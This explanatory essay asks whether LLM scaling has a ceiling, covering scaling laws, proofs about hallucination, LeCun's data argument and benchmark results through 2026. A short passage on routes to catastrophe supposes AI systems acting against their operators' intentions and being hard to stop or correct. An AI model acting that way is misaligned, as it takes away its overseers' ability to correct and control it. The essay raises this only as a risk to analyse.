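# The dangers of the current approach to AI, and what they would be if it has a ceiling

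## What is the dominant approach to AI, and what would it mean for it to have a ceiling?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that people use their intelligence for, such as translating a text, writing a program or diagnosing an illness. Researchers have tried many approaches since the 1950s, including writing out the rules by hand. Most of today's leading systems use statistical learning, in which a program extracts patterns from examples, and developers now pursue this approach with very large amounts of data and computing power. Its best-known product is the large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train on a very large amount of text to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and complete tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs.

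For several years, developers improved LLMs mainly by scaling, which means using more training data, larger models and more computing power. Some of them expect this approach, with refinements, to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Others expect a ceiling, a limit that more scaling cannot remove. The disagreement matters for safety because many people fear AI mainly for what AGI might do, and a ceiling would seem to prevent AGI. Whether it would also prevent the danger depends on what the approach consists of and what kind of ceiling it has.

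### From text to agent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers turn such a network into a product. They first collect text from across the internet, filter out duplicates and harmful material, and split the rest into tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

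The next stage is pre-training, in which the network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly so that this token would have been more probable. For example, a network whose parameters encode some geography will predict the token after "The capital of France is" better than one whose parameters encode only grammar. Over many examples, the procedure therefore favours parameters that encode geography, although nobody has written the facts in. Pre-training runs through billions or trillions of examples and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism gives more weight to the parts of the input that matter most for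 the prediction.

The result, a base model, continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and the algorithm rewards the kinds they prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answers, such as whether a sum is right or a piece of code passes its tests. This second method can reward a correct solution that no person has ever written down. That complicates the common criticism that LLMs can only imitate what people have written, although the criticism describes pre-training fairly well.

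Developers can also use more computing power when a model answers a question. Reasoning systems write a long "chain of thought" before they give a final answer. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until ground, and sits dry until drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "a sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues, and settled on the coffee bean. By the time of that report, capability gains were coming increasingly from further training and from computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone. "Scaling" therefore covers more than it did in 2022, and an argument that one kind of scaling has run out may not apply to the others.

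The last step is to let the model act. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages, rather than only answering questions. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness, which is ordinary code wrapped around the model. If the job is to repair a faulty program, the harness puts the file and a list of permitted commands into the prompt. The model outputs a command to run the tests, and the harness runs it and adds the error message to the next prompt. The loop continues until the tests pass or the harness stops it.

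In this arrangement the model produces only text, and the harness turns that text into actions. What an agent can do therefore depends on the files, accounts and machines its operators connect, as well as on the model. An operator can quickly make the same model considerably more dangerous by giving it the password to a bank account.

### What a scaling law measures

Much of the confidence in scaling, and some of the talk of ceilings, goes back to formulas known as scaling laws. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as data, size or computing power grows. The usual form comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text:

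L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of prediction error. It is the average, over all the tokens in a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It would be zero if the model gave every correct token a probability of one. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^a is the penalty for a model of finite size, and B/D^b is the penalty for finite training data. A and B set how large these penalties are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. E is the irreducible term, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of natural text, its built-in unpredictability. For example, no model can predict with certainty whether a writer will follow "She opened the" with "door", "letter" or "window".

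Their constants are now mostly of historical interest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed about 240 data points from a figure in the original paper and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the printed constants made the fit worse. They estimate E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

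Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table applies these numbers to an example that starts with a model a tenth of Chinchilla's size, trained on a tenth of the data, and multiplies both by ten at each step. Training computation grows roughly as N times D, so each row takes about a hundred times as much computation as the one above.

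| Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Computation (Chinchilla = 1) | Loss above E | Total loss | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.01 | 0.3561 | 2.1733 | – |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.1567 | 1.9739 | 0.1994 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.0690 | 1.8862 | 0.0877 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.0304 | 1.8476 | 0.0386 |

Each hundredfold increase produces less than half the improvement of the one before. People mean these diminishing returns when they say that scaling is running down. The formula has no point where progress stops, and the gap above E shrinks by about 56 per cent at every step for as long as somebody can pay. Data may run out before money does. The *International AI Safety Report* cites an estimate of about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text on the public internet, which is less than the third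 row needs.

There are good reasons not to read E as the ceiling of the whole approach. The first estimate of E was 1.69, and the re-estimate raised it by 0.12, a larger change than the gain from a hundredfold increase in computation beyond Chinchilla. E also varies with the text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports fitted values of 1.367 for one dataset, Cosmopedia, and 2.400 for another, RedPajama. For computer code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports 0.2193 with the Hoffmann formula, while a rival formula fitted to code models gave a limit near zero. Leaving E out also affects the results. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), doing so changed the fitted exponent for one family of models by nearly a factor of two.

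The formula is also less dependable outside the range of data used to fit it. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) had to drop the runs with the least training data from its fit because they did not yet follow the power law. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Hoffmann formula describes the original data well as a whole, but its predictions for larger runs get worse the further their computation exceeds that of the runs used to fit it. The *International AI Safety Report* calls scaling laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees", which seems right.

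A deeper problem is that loss and ability are different quantities. A model whose loss reached E would predict text as well as possible, but the formula does not show what that model could or could not do. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of them easy to predict, so a tiny change in the average can accompany a large change on the few tokens that decide whether a proof is valid.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and estimated the best score attainable at each level of pre-training computation. The resulting curves level off as computation increases. On most of the tests, a curve fitted to older models also held for newer ones. In mathematics, however, the attainable score kept rising from one generation to the next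 at the same level of pre-training computation, so the limit on what pre-training alone delivers did not limit the finished system.

### Plateau, missing ability, error floor

People who say LLMs have a ceiling make at least three different claims, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to the others.

The simplest kind of ceiling is a plateau, where performance stops rising or rises too slowly to matter. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, drew up four scenarios for 2030 for the *International AI Safety Report*, and two are of this type. In one, progress stalls, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960 at around 500 knots. In the other, it slows, as the discovery of antibiotics did once researchers had found the easy ones. The OECD lists a fall in investment among the possible causes of a stall. That would end scaling without showing that scaling had stopped working,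 and progress could resume when investment recovered.

A missing ability is a different kind of ceiling, in which the systems keep improving at some things but never acquire other abilities that matter. The clearest statement of this view is a correction that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes added in June 2026 to his post *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023). In the post, he had described himself as someone who expected LLMs to level off before they reached "transformative AI", his term for AI that would radically change the world. He stood by the post but regretted the word "plateau". He pointed out that chess engines show no sign of a plateau, since each version of the program Stockfish easily beats the one before, yet no one expects a chess engine to take over the world. He wrote that he should have said LLMs might go on getting better at some things indefinitely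 while remaining bad at others they would need in order to be transformative.

Byrnes adds that one could still speak of a plateau in a special sense. If a test is half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, a chess engine's score will stick at 50 per cent however strong its chess becomes. A flat average may therefore hide rapid improvement in half of what the test measures. A rising average does not refute Byrnes, because the whole rise may come from the half that was never in dispute. It would count against him only if AI gained the particular ability he thinks is missing.

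His refusal to argue for his view in public is therefore awkward. His reason is that a correct account of what LLMs lack would help people build the dangerous kind of AI sooner. He gave one hint in his comments on the post, where he said he believed that reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, had to play a far more central part than it did in the LLMs of 2023. Developers have since given it a larger part, but it is hard to tell from outside whether that part is now large enough by his standard. The chess analogy shows only that a system can keep improving endlessly and still have a permanent gap. Chess engines play one game because their makers built them for it, whereas the list of things LLMs can do has kept growing.

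The remaining sense is an error floor, where the rate of mistakes stops falling before it is low enough for a given use. One wrong answer in a hundred is a nuisance in a tool that drafts emails but unacceptable in one that sets drug doses, so whether a system has this kind of ceiling depends on what it is used for. A system with an error floor may still solve problems that defeat most experts, yet occasionally fail at something trivial.

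Some error floors come from the task rather than the model. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve. If a patient's file lacks a test result, scaling the model won't recover it, but ordering the test will. Majumdar calls this kind of uncertainty resolvable. Another kind remains whatever information is added, because some tasks, such as creative writing, have no fixed right answer. The same analysis explains why the irreducible term E is a poor guide to mistakes. Many differently worded programs can satisfy one specification, so the next token of a program is uncertain even when a model could produce working code every time.

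### What is it that has the limit?

A second ambiguity is what supposedly has the ceiling. The claim may be only about today's language models. A much broader claim is about deep learning, which covers every method that trains neural networks with many layers. The broadest is about all statistical learning, which also includes methods that don't use such networks, and perhaps methods not yet invented.

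These categories nest inside one another. If no statistical method could ever achieve some ability, then no LLM could, but a limit on LLMs need not apply to every statistical method. Similarly, propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, which limited the speed of propeller aircraft in practice, but jet aircraft soon flew faster. An argument that the world's supply of text is running out concerns systems that learn from text. It has little bearing on AlphaFold 3, a deep-learning system that predicts the structures of biological molecules, or on the networks that steer robots, so showing that deep learning as a whole has a ceiling would take a different argument.

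Even "today's language models" is a loose description. A reader commenting on Byrnes's post distinguished three versions of the claim that they will not reach AGI: that the present design will not get there merely by growing; that no transformer will get there by learning to predict language, though one with another training objective might; and that no transformer language model will, though a language model of another design might. The term "LLM" has also broadened. Van Duijn and colleagues apply it, where the context allows, to large transformers that process images, code and tool commands along with language. A sceptic who said in 2022 that LLMs would never do a certain thing was therefore talking about a narrower class of machine than the term now covers. This lets defenders count every addition as a success for scaling, and sceptics count it as proof that scaling failed.

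*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay, offers a better way to put the question. It lists the landmarks on the way to current systems: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022, and chains of thought in 2024. It treats this list as an evolutionary tree and asks how far back a "new paradigm" would branch off, if AGI needs one. If it branched off after the transformer, developers might need one more addition of the kind they have made every few years, but if it branched off before deep learning, they would have to discard most of what they know how to do. LLMs would have a ceiling in either case, but the length of the delay would be quite different.

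Majumdar's reliability ceiling does not fit this scheme because it holds for every architecture. It would also limit a human expert who had only the same information, so it is not a weakness specific to LLMs, although it may be a good reason not to let an LLM make certain decisions.

### Routes to catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting damage to society. AI could contribute to such harm through misuse, accident or loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* instead groups accidents and loss of control under "malfunctions", and adds a category of systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market, which arise from widespread use. Accidents and loss of control are separate categories here because they require very different capabilities of the system.

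In misuse, a person with bad intentions uses the system for skill or labour they lack, for instance in a cyberattack or in work on a biological weapon. The person can also do the planning, discard wrong answers and try again. A missing ability in the system therefore protects the victims only if the attacker cannot make up for it.

An accident can happen when someone puts an unreliable system where its errors matter, even if nobody intends harm and the system is not very intelligent. An error floor makes such accidents more likely the more people forget that it exists. The harm can be widespread when many organisations rely on the same model, because the copies can make the same mistake together, which engineers call correlated failure.

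Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot easily stop or correct them. It appears to require more capable AI than other kinds of catastrophe do, since a system that could neither stick to a plan nor work around obstacles would be easy to switch off. A ceiling would therefore do the most to prevent this kind of catastrophe, provided it was low enough and limited those abilities.

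The question is which dangers require a system more capable than the ceiling allows, and which require only systems that people can already build, connected to enough of the world. A ceiling on LLMs protects against the first group only until someone finds a different way of building AI that goes past it.

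## Is there good reason to think the approach has a ceiling?

Sceptics have tried to prove mathematically that LLMs will always make certain mistakes, and they also point to things that a small child does easily and no machine can do. Most of the proofs are valid, but few show how often the mistakes occur, and several also apply to people. Results from the past year also make it hard to argue that there is a general plateau. The claims that hold up best are that AI systems lack particular abilities and that, in particular uses, their error rate can't fall below a certain level.

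### The price of a smaller error

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, judge LLMs by the standards of computer simulation, where researchers know how quickly an error shrinks as they use more computation. If the error falls as C^−α, where C is the amount of computation and α is a fitted exponent, then reducing the error tenfold takes 10^(1/α) times as much computation. In the Monte Carlo method, which estimates quantities by random sampling, α is 1/2, so a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as much computation, which scientists already consider a lot. For LLMs, Coveney and Succi take α to be 0.1, so the same reduction takes 10^10, or ten billion, times as much. They conclude that scaling cannot make LLMs reliable enough for science.

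Coveney and Succi call 0.1, a round number, generous. Their exponents come from a 2020 paper by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* found exponents of 0.075 for the number of parameters, 0.095 for the amount of data and only 0.05 for computation. Coveney and Succi point out that with an exponent of 0.05, a tenfold cut takes 10^20 times as much computation.

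Both figures depend heavily on which formula one fits. Kaplan's has no irreducible term, so it implies that scaling could remove all of the loss. The Hoffmann formula separates out an irreducible part, E, and the rest of the loss falls faster. With the re-estimated exponents, and with computation divided optimally between parameters and data, the loss above E falls roughly as C^−0.18. Cutting that part tenfold takes about 400,000 times the computation, which is some 25,000 times less than ten billion. The total loss could never fall tenfold under this formula, however, because E makes up most of it.

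None of these figures measures how much computation it takes to make fewer mistakes. Coveney and Succi admit that equating loss with error is "not entirely correct", since a slightly wrong prediction of the next word often does no harm, especially in a chain of reasoning that the model can revise. They also leave reasoning models out of their analysis, which is an important omission. Suppose a model gets a problem wrong one time in ten, and a program can reliably check its answers. If the model makes three independent attempts, all three fail only one time in a thousand, so the error falls a hundredfold for three times the computation. The gain is smaller in practice, because attempts tend to share mistakes and many problems have no reliable checker, but the scaling exponent doesn't determine its size. Coveney and Succi recommend a version of this method, in which the LLM proposes steps and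 other components evaluate them. Their example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses an LLM to write variants of a program and keeps the ones that work. They doubt, though, that agents built from LLMs can escape the LLMs' weaknesses.

They also try to explain why the exponents are so small. The layers of a neural network can turn bell-shaped inputs into outputs with "fat tails", in which extreme values are fairly common. Estimating such a distribution takes far more data, 10,000 times as many samples in one of their examples. But they concede that a distribution can stop being bell-shaped without growing fat tails, and that the functions most networks now use seem to guard against fat tails. Their explanation is therefore a conjecture. The wall in the paper's title is also a conjecture. In their strict sense, a wall would be a point where more resources made the results worse,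 and they say that LLMs have not reached one.

There is still a good argument, based on cost, that pre-training will plateau. Coveney and Succi give the example of GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model that improved on its predecessor in writing and empathy but hardly at all in mathematics and science. The argument doesn't imply a similar limit for people, who learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the text that an LLM needs.

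### Proofs that some error is inevitable

A second group of arguments comes from the theory of computation. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) collects several of them under the heading of hallucination. The word usually means a fluent, confident falsehood, but in the proofs it covers any wrong output.

Their first proof uses diagonalisation, a method the mathematician Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) had already applied it to LLMs. They number all the possible models and all the possible questions, then define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question.

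The step is valid, but it relies on an invented set of correct answers, chosen so that each model gets something wrong. It does not show that any model must be wrong about the boiling point of water, or about anything else that people want to know. It also applies to far more than LLMs, since a model with a calculator is another program on the list, and so is a human brain if what a brain does is computable.

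Mohsin and colleagues then claim that each model fails on infinitely many questions, but their proof contains a slip. It matches question k with the model whose number is the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof guarantees only one failure per model, as before. Matching each model with infinitely many questions would repair the proof.

The next proof concerns a kind of question that programmers do ask LLMs, such as whether a loop will terminate. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. It follows that an LLM that always answers such questions yes or no must be wrong infinitely often. If it were wrong only a finite number of times, someone could put the correct answers to those questions in a table, and the LLM and the table together would do what Turing proved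 impossible. But no human programmer can answer every such question either, and the proof assumes that the LLM never admits it can't tell, which would be the sensible response.

Something that happens infinitely often can still be very rare. There are infinitely many powers of ten, but only nine whole numbers below a billion are powers of ten. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that, with a suitable algorithm and enough good data, the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily small. It concludes that the failures people see in practice come from the data or the algorithm, not from the limits of computation.

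That reply depends on having "enough good data". *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that such proofs assume a closed world, in which the training data fairly represent the conditions of use. In an open world, no finite amount of past data can guarantee correct answers in the future. This seems right, but the same difficulty, known in philosophy as the problem of induction, affects everyone who learns from experience. The paper accepts the comparison with people and treats hallucination as a by-product of intelligence. On that view, hallucination can hardly be what keeps LLMs below human level.

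Mohsin and colleagues' argument from finite capacity comes closer to a practical limit. There are at most about 2^c models that can be described in c bits, but there are 2^n ways to answer n yes-or-no questions. Once n is larger than c, there are sets of answers that no model of that size can reproduce. This matters for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can only memorise, but not for answers that follow a rule, since a short program can add any two numbers. Human memory is finite too, and both people and LLMs can compensate by looking things up. Mohsin and colleagues reply that looking things up reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them, because a search may return the wrong passage or the model may misread the right one.

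They also estimate how many examples a model needs to learn m unrelated yes-or-no facts. Their minimum grows as (m/ε²) × log(m/δ), where ε is the acceptable error rate and δ is the chance of missing that target. Taken literally, with both set at one per cent, the formula gives about 180 billion examples for a million facts, which looks too pessimistic. If every example states one of the facts at random and none is false, about 18 million examples will include all of them with 99 per cent probability, and a model that remembered them would make no mistakes. The real difficulty is that text repeats some facts, such as film stars' birthdays, thousands of times and never mentions others, such as most people's birthdays.

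### Facts that appear once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) works out how often a model must invent facts of this kind. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Their main step compares writing with a true-or-false quiz. Half of the statements in the quiz are true, and the other half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random. Any language model can take the quiz if one counts it as answering "true" whenever it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

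error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in the quiz) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ here measures how badly the model's probabilities match those of its training text. Pre-training tends to keep δ small.

The formula can be applied to a single unknown birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as false. It therefore gets the true half of the quiz wrong, an error rate of 1/2, and δ is zero. By the formula, its error rate when it writes a date is at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent, as expected from picking dates at random.

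Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are unknown in this way by counting those that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, then roughly a fifth of her next sightings will probably be of species she has never seen. Likewise, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper with the same idea, notes that the titles of published articles usually appear many times. A model is therefore not statistically bound to invent references, and there must be another cause when chatbots do.

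Unlike the proofs from computation, this one gives an error rate, and the rate can be high. But it holds only for models that reproduce the patterns of their training text, as base models do. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. It escapes the bound because it imitates the text badly, so its δ is large. Further training can therefore teach a model to decline when it is unsure, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests for the guessing that remains. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with one chance in ten of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while a blank earns zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, co-author Vempala (2025) proposes subtracting points for errors. If a wrong answer lost nine points, guessing would raise the expected score only for a model that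 was more than 90 per cent sure.

Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in hallucination being curable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) also reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less, but that the problem remains stubborn. Even so, a model can in principle avoid hallucinating by declining to answer when it is unsure. It then answers fewer questions, but the user gets no answer where there used to be a wrong one, which is usually a good exchange for a pharmacist. People do the same, and nobody thinks a doctor less intelligent because she doesn't know a stranger's birthday. Search tools reduce the problem further when the fact is on record somewhere, but when the search finds nothing, a model that has learned to guess will probably guess.

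### Missing information and accumulating mistakes

Majumdar criticises proofs like those of Mohsin and colleagues for showing that failures must exist without showing how many to expect. His reliability ceiling is an attempt to do better. As a formula, it is

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output, measured in bits, and I(X;Y) is the number of those bits that the input supplies. Suppose a patient has one of four equally likely diseases, which makes two bits of uncertainty, and the file rules out two of them, which supplies one bit. Then R* is 1/2. The proof that no model can exceed R* rests on a standard result, the data processing inequality, according to which nobody, human or machine, can add information about the disease by processing the file more cleverly. A blood test that tells the remaining two diseases apart would raise R* to 1.

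Majumdar can't observe these quantities directly, so he looks for signs of them in benchmark scores. On the mathematics tests where the leading models' scores have converged, they are close to perfect, while on most writing tests they have converged well below the maximum. This fits the theory, but it is weak evidence about the models because a judge of creative writing may never give anyone full marks.

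The same paper describes a separate problem. An LLM writes one token at a time, so each mistake becomes part of the input for the next step. If every step has at least a probability ε of an unrecoverable error, the probability of an acceptable output after L steps is at most e^(−εL). When ε is one in a thousand, that limit is 37 per cent after 1,000 tokens and less than one per cent after 5,000.

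This would severely limit performance on long tasks, but it assumes that later tokens never correct an earlier mistake. Reasoning models do go back over their work, and agents run tests. Majumdar shows that a checker that finds and repairs deviations slows the decay. He also shows that the checker works better for computer code, where mistakes tend to show up near where they occur, than for a poem, where one mistake can spoil the whole. He finds both sides partly right about whether LLMs are hitting a wall, because scaling works, but performance approaches limits that differ from task to task. The limits he describes are minimum error rates, and these can change for tasks with checkable answers.

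### A child's eyes and the internet's text

Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, argues for a missing ability, and he rests much of his case on a comparison of data. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reported the latest version in November 2026. A typical LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens, at roughly three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve delivers about 2 megabytes a second. The sums are:

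- Text: 20 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 terabytes.
- Vision: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = about 115 terabytes.

By LeCun's rounded figures, a small child has received about as much raw data through the eyes as the largest models have received in text, about 100 terabytes each. The rounding is fair for the text if one takes his upper figure of 30 trillion tokens. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, because text leaves out most of what there is to know about objects, causes and space.

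The arithmetic does not support a conclusion this strong. If the child and the model receive about the same amount of data, the amount cannot explain why the child understands a falling cup better. The difference would have to come from the kind of data, an assumption that the comparison does not test. Raw bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, and text is repetitive too, so the useful content of each could be far smaller than its size in bytes, and the reduction could be greater for one than the other. The figures used in the calculation are also uncertain. The Decoder, reporting an earlier version of the argument, put the optic nerve's data rate at 20 megabytes a second, which over 16,000 hours would make ten times the total that LeCun claims. Children born blind are another problem for the argument, because they receive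 none of this visual data and still grow up to reason about the world. However, they can touch things and move among them, which a text model cannot.

LeCun may be right about text alone, but developers now also train leading models on images, and some systems on video. *Data-hungry World Models* (Chatellier, 2026) reports that a model called V-JEPA 2 required over one million hours of video, more than 60 times the waking life of a four-year-old. No one claims that it has a four-year-old's understanding. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of visual data is the obstacle, but it supports a broader suspicion that today's methods learn far less from each hour of experience than a child does.

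LeCun's second argument is about method. Language models predict text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, a model that tries to predict each pixel produces a blurry average. LeCun's alternative, JEPA, learns an abstract description of a scene and predicts the next description, ignoring unpredictable detail. V-JEPA 2 belongs to this family, so the million hours count against his own method too. JEPA also uses neural networks that learn statistically from large amounts of data, so if LeCun is right, the ceiling applies to models that learn from text, not to deep learning as a whole.

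### Earlier forecasts of a wall

Many researchers shared his doubts about scale. *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, included a survey with 475 respondents, most of them academics. Of these, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI.

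This figure is old, though people still cite it as the view of the field. AAAI published the report in March 2025, about six months after reasoning models became available to the public, and the respondents had seen none of the results of the following year and a half. They also chose to answer and were not a random sample of researchers. Given the question's wording, someone could say that scaling alone would fail and still expect AGI soon from scaling combined with new kinds of training. The survey is good evidence that confidence in pure scaling was a minority view among academics in early 2025, but weak evidence of what the same people would say now.

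An earlier prediction of a wall came from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. He argued that scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, that lower prediction error was not the same as comprehension, and that deep learning suited uses where rough results were good enough. The title was wrong as a forecast of a plateau, since GPT-4 came out a year later and progress continued after that. His complaint about reliability, which concerns an error floor rather than a plateau, has held up much better. Because he made both claims under one title, it has been easier for each side to say that events proved it right.

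Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a narrower claim in November 2024, when he told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. That agrees with Coveney and Succi's example of GPT-4.5. The plateau didn't stop progress, because developers had already begun to put more computing power into reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought.

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who formerly led Cohere's research laboratory, argues more generally in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relation between training computation and performance is uncertain and changes quickly, so size is a poor guide to what a model can do. Small recent models often beat much larger old ones. Her examples include Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters. She also notes that engineers can remove many of a network's weights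 after training with little loss in performance, which suggests that a network needs more weights to learn than it needs afterwards.

The Llama example partly reflects another kind of scaling, because Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. But multiplying parameters by tokens still gives Llama less than a fifth of Falcon's training computation, so most of the improvement must come from better data and methods. Hooker's argument undermines both the belief that bigger models are the only way forward and the belief that progress must end when models stop growing.

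### The record since 2025

The measurements since then are the main reason to doubt a plateau. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts OpenAI's newest flagship at 167. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, close to the rate of about 14 that Epoch finds since September 2024 and faster than the rate before that. A general slowdown would show up in the index, and none has, though the index cannot reveal an ability that none of its tests measures, as Byrnes's half-chess, half-sports example shows.

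Scores on individual tests have risen faster. Tier 4 of FrontierMath consists of research-level mathematics problems, and when Epoch introduced it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6 per cent by September 2026. The two figures come from different versions of Tier 4. Epoch had found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and its corrected Tier 4, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), has 43 problems instead of 50. Correcting faulty problems can raise scores, but it cannot explain a rise this large.

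ARC-AGI-3 bears more directly on missing abilities. It puts a system into small interactive puzzles without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the best score among leading models was 0.50 per cent in its paper on the March release, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it reported 62.7 per cent for Astra with the standard harness it uses to compare systems on equal terms. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with another harness, which included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. The second score shows how much of an apparent limit may lie in the code around a model, but it is not further progress over time.

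| Measure | Earlier result | Later result | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 (August 2025) | 167 (September 2026) | Covers only what its benchmarks test |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | Epoch corrected the problems in between |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | Developers can practise on similar puzzles |
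| METR 50% time horizon | 3 hours 34 minutes (August 2025) | at least 16 hours (March 2026) | Too few long tasks to measure further |

These scores do not show how much of the improvement came from scale. Developers publish little about how they train their leading models, and over the same period they changed the training data, the reinforcement learning, the harness and the amount of computation used to run the models. Zhang and colleagues found that mathematics scores kept rising at a fixed level of pre-training computation, which suggests that new training methods produced much of the improvement. The results therefore refute a plateau in the approach as developers now practise it, but leave open whether the gains from larger pre-training runs alone would have levelled off. Coveney and Succi's evidence is strongest for the claim that they would have.

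The newest claim came in November 2026, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpoge announced that he had completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). The hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, is among the most famous open problems in mathematics. The announcement should carry little weight until other mathematicians have checked the proof, especially since a person took part in it.

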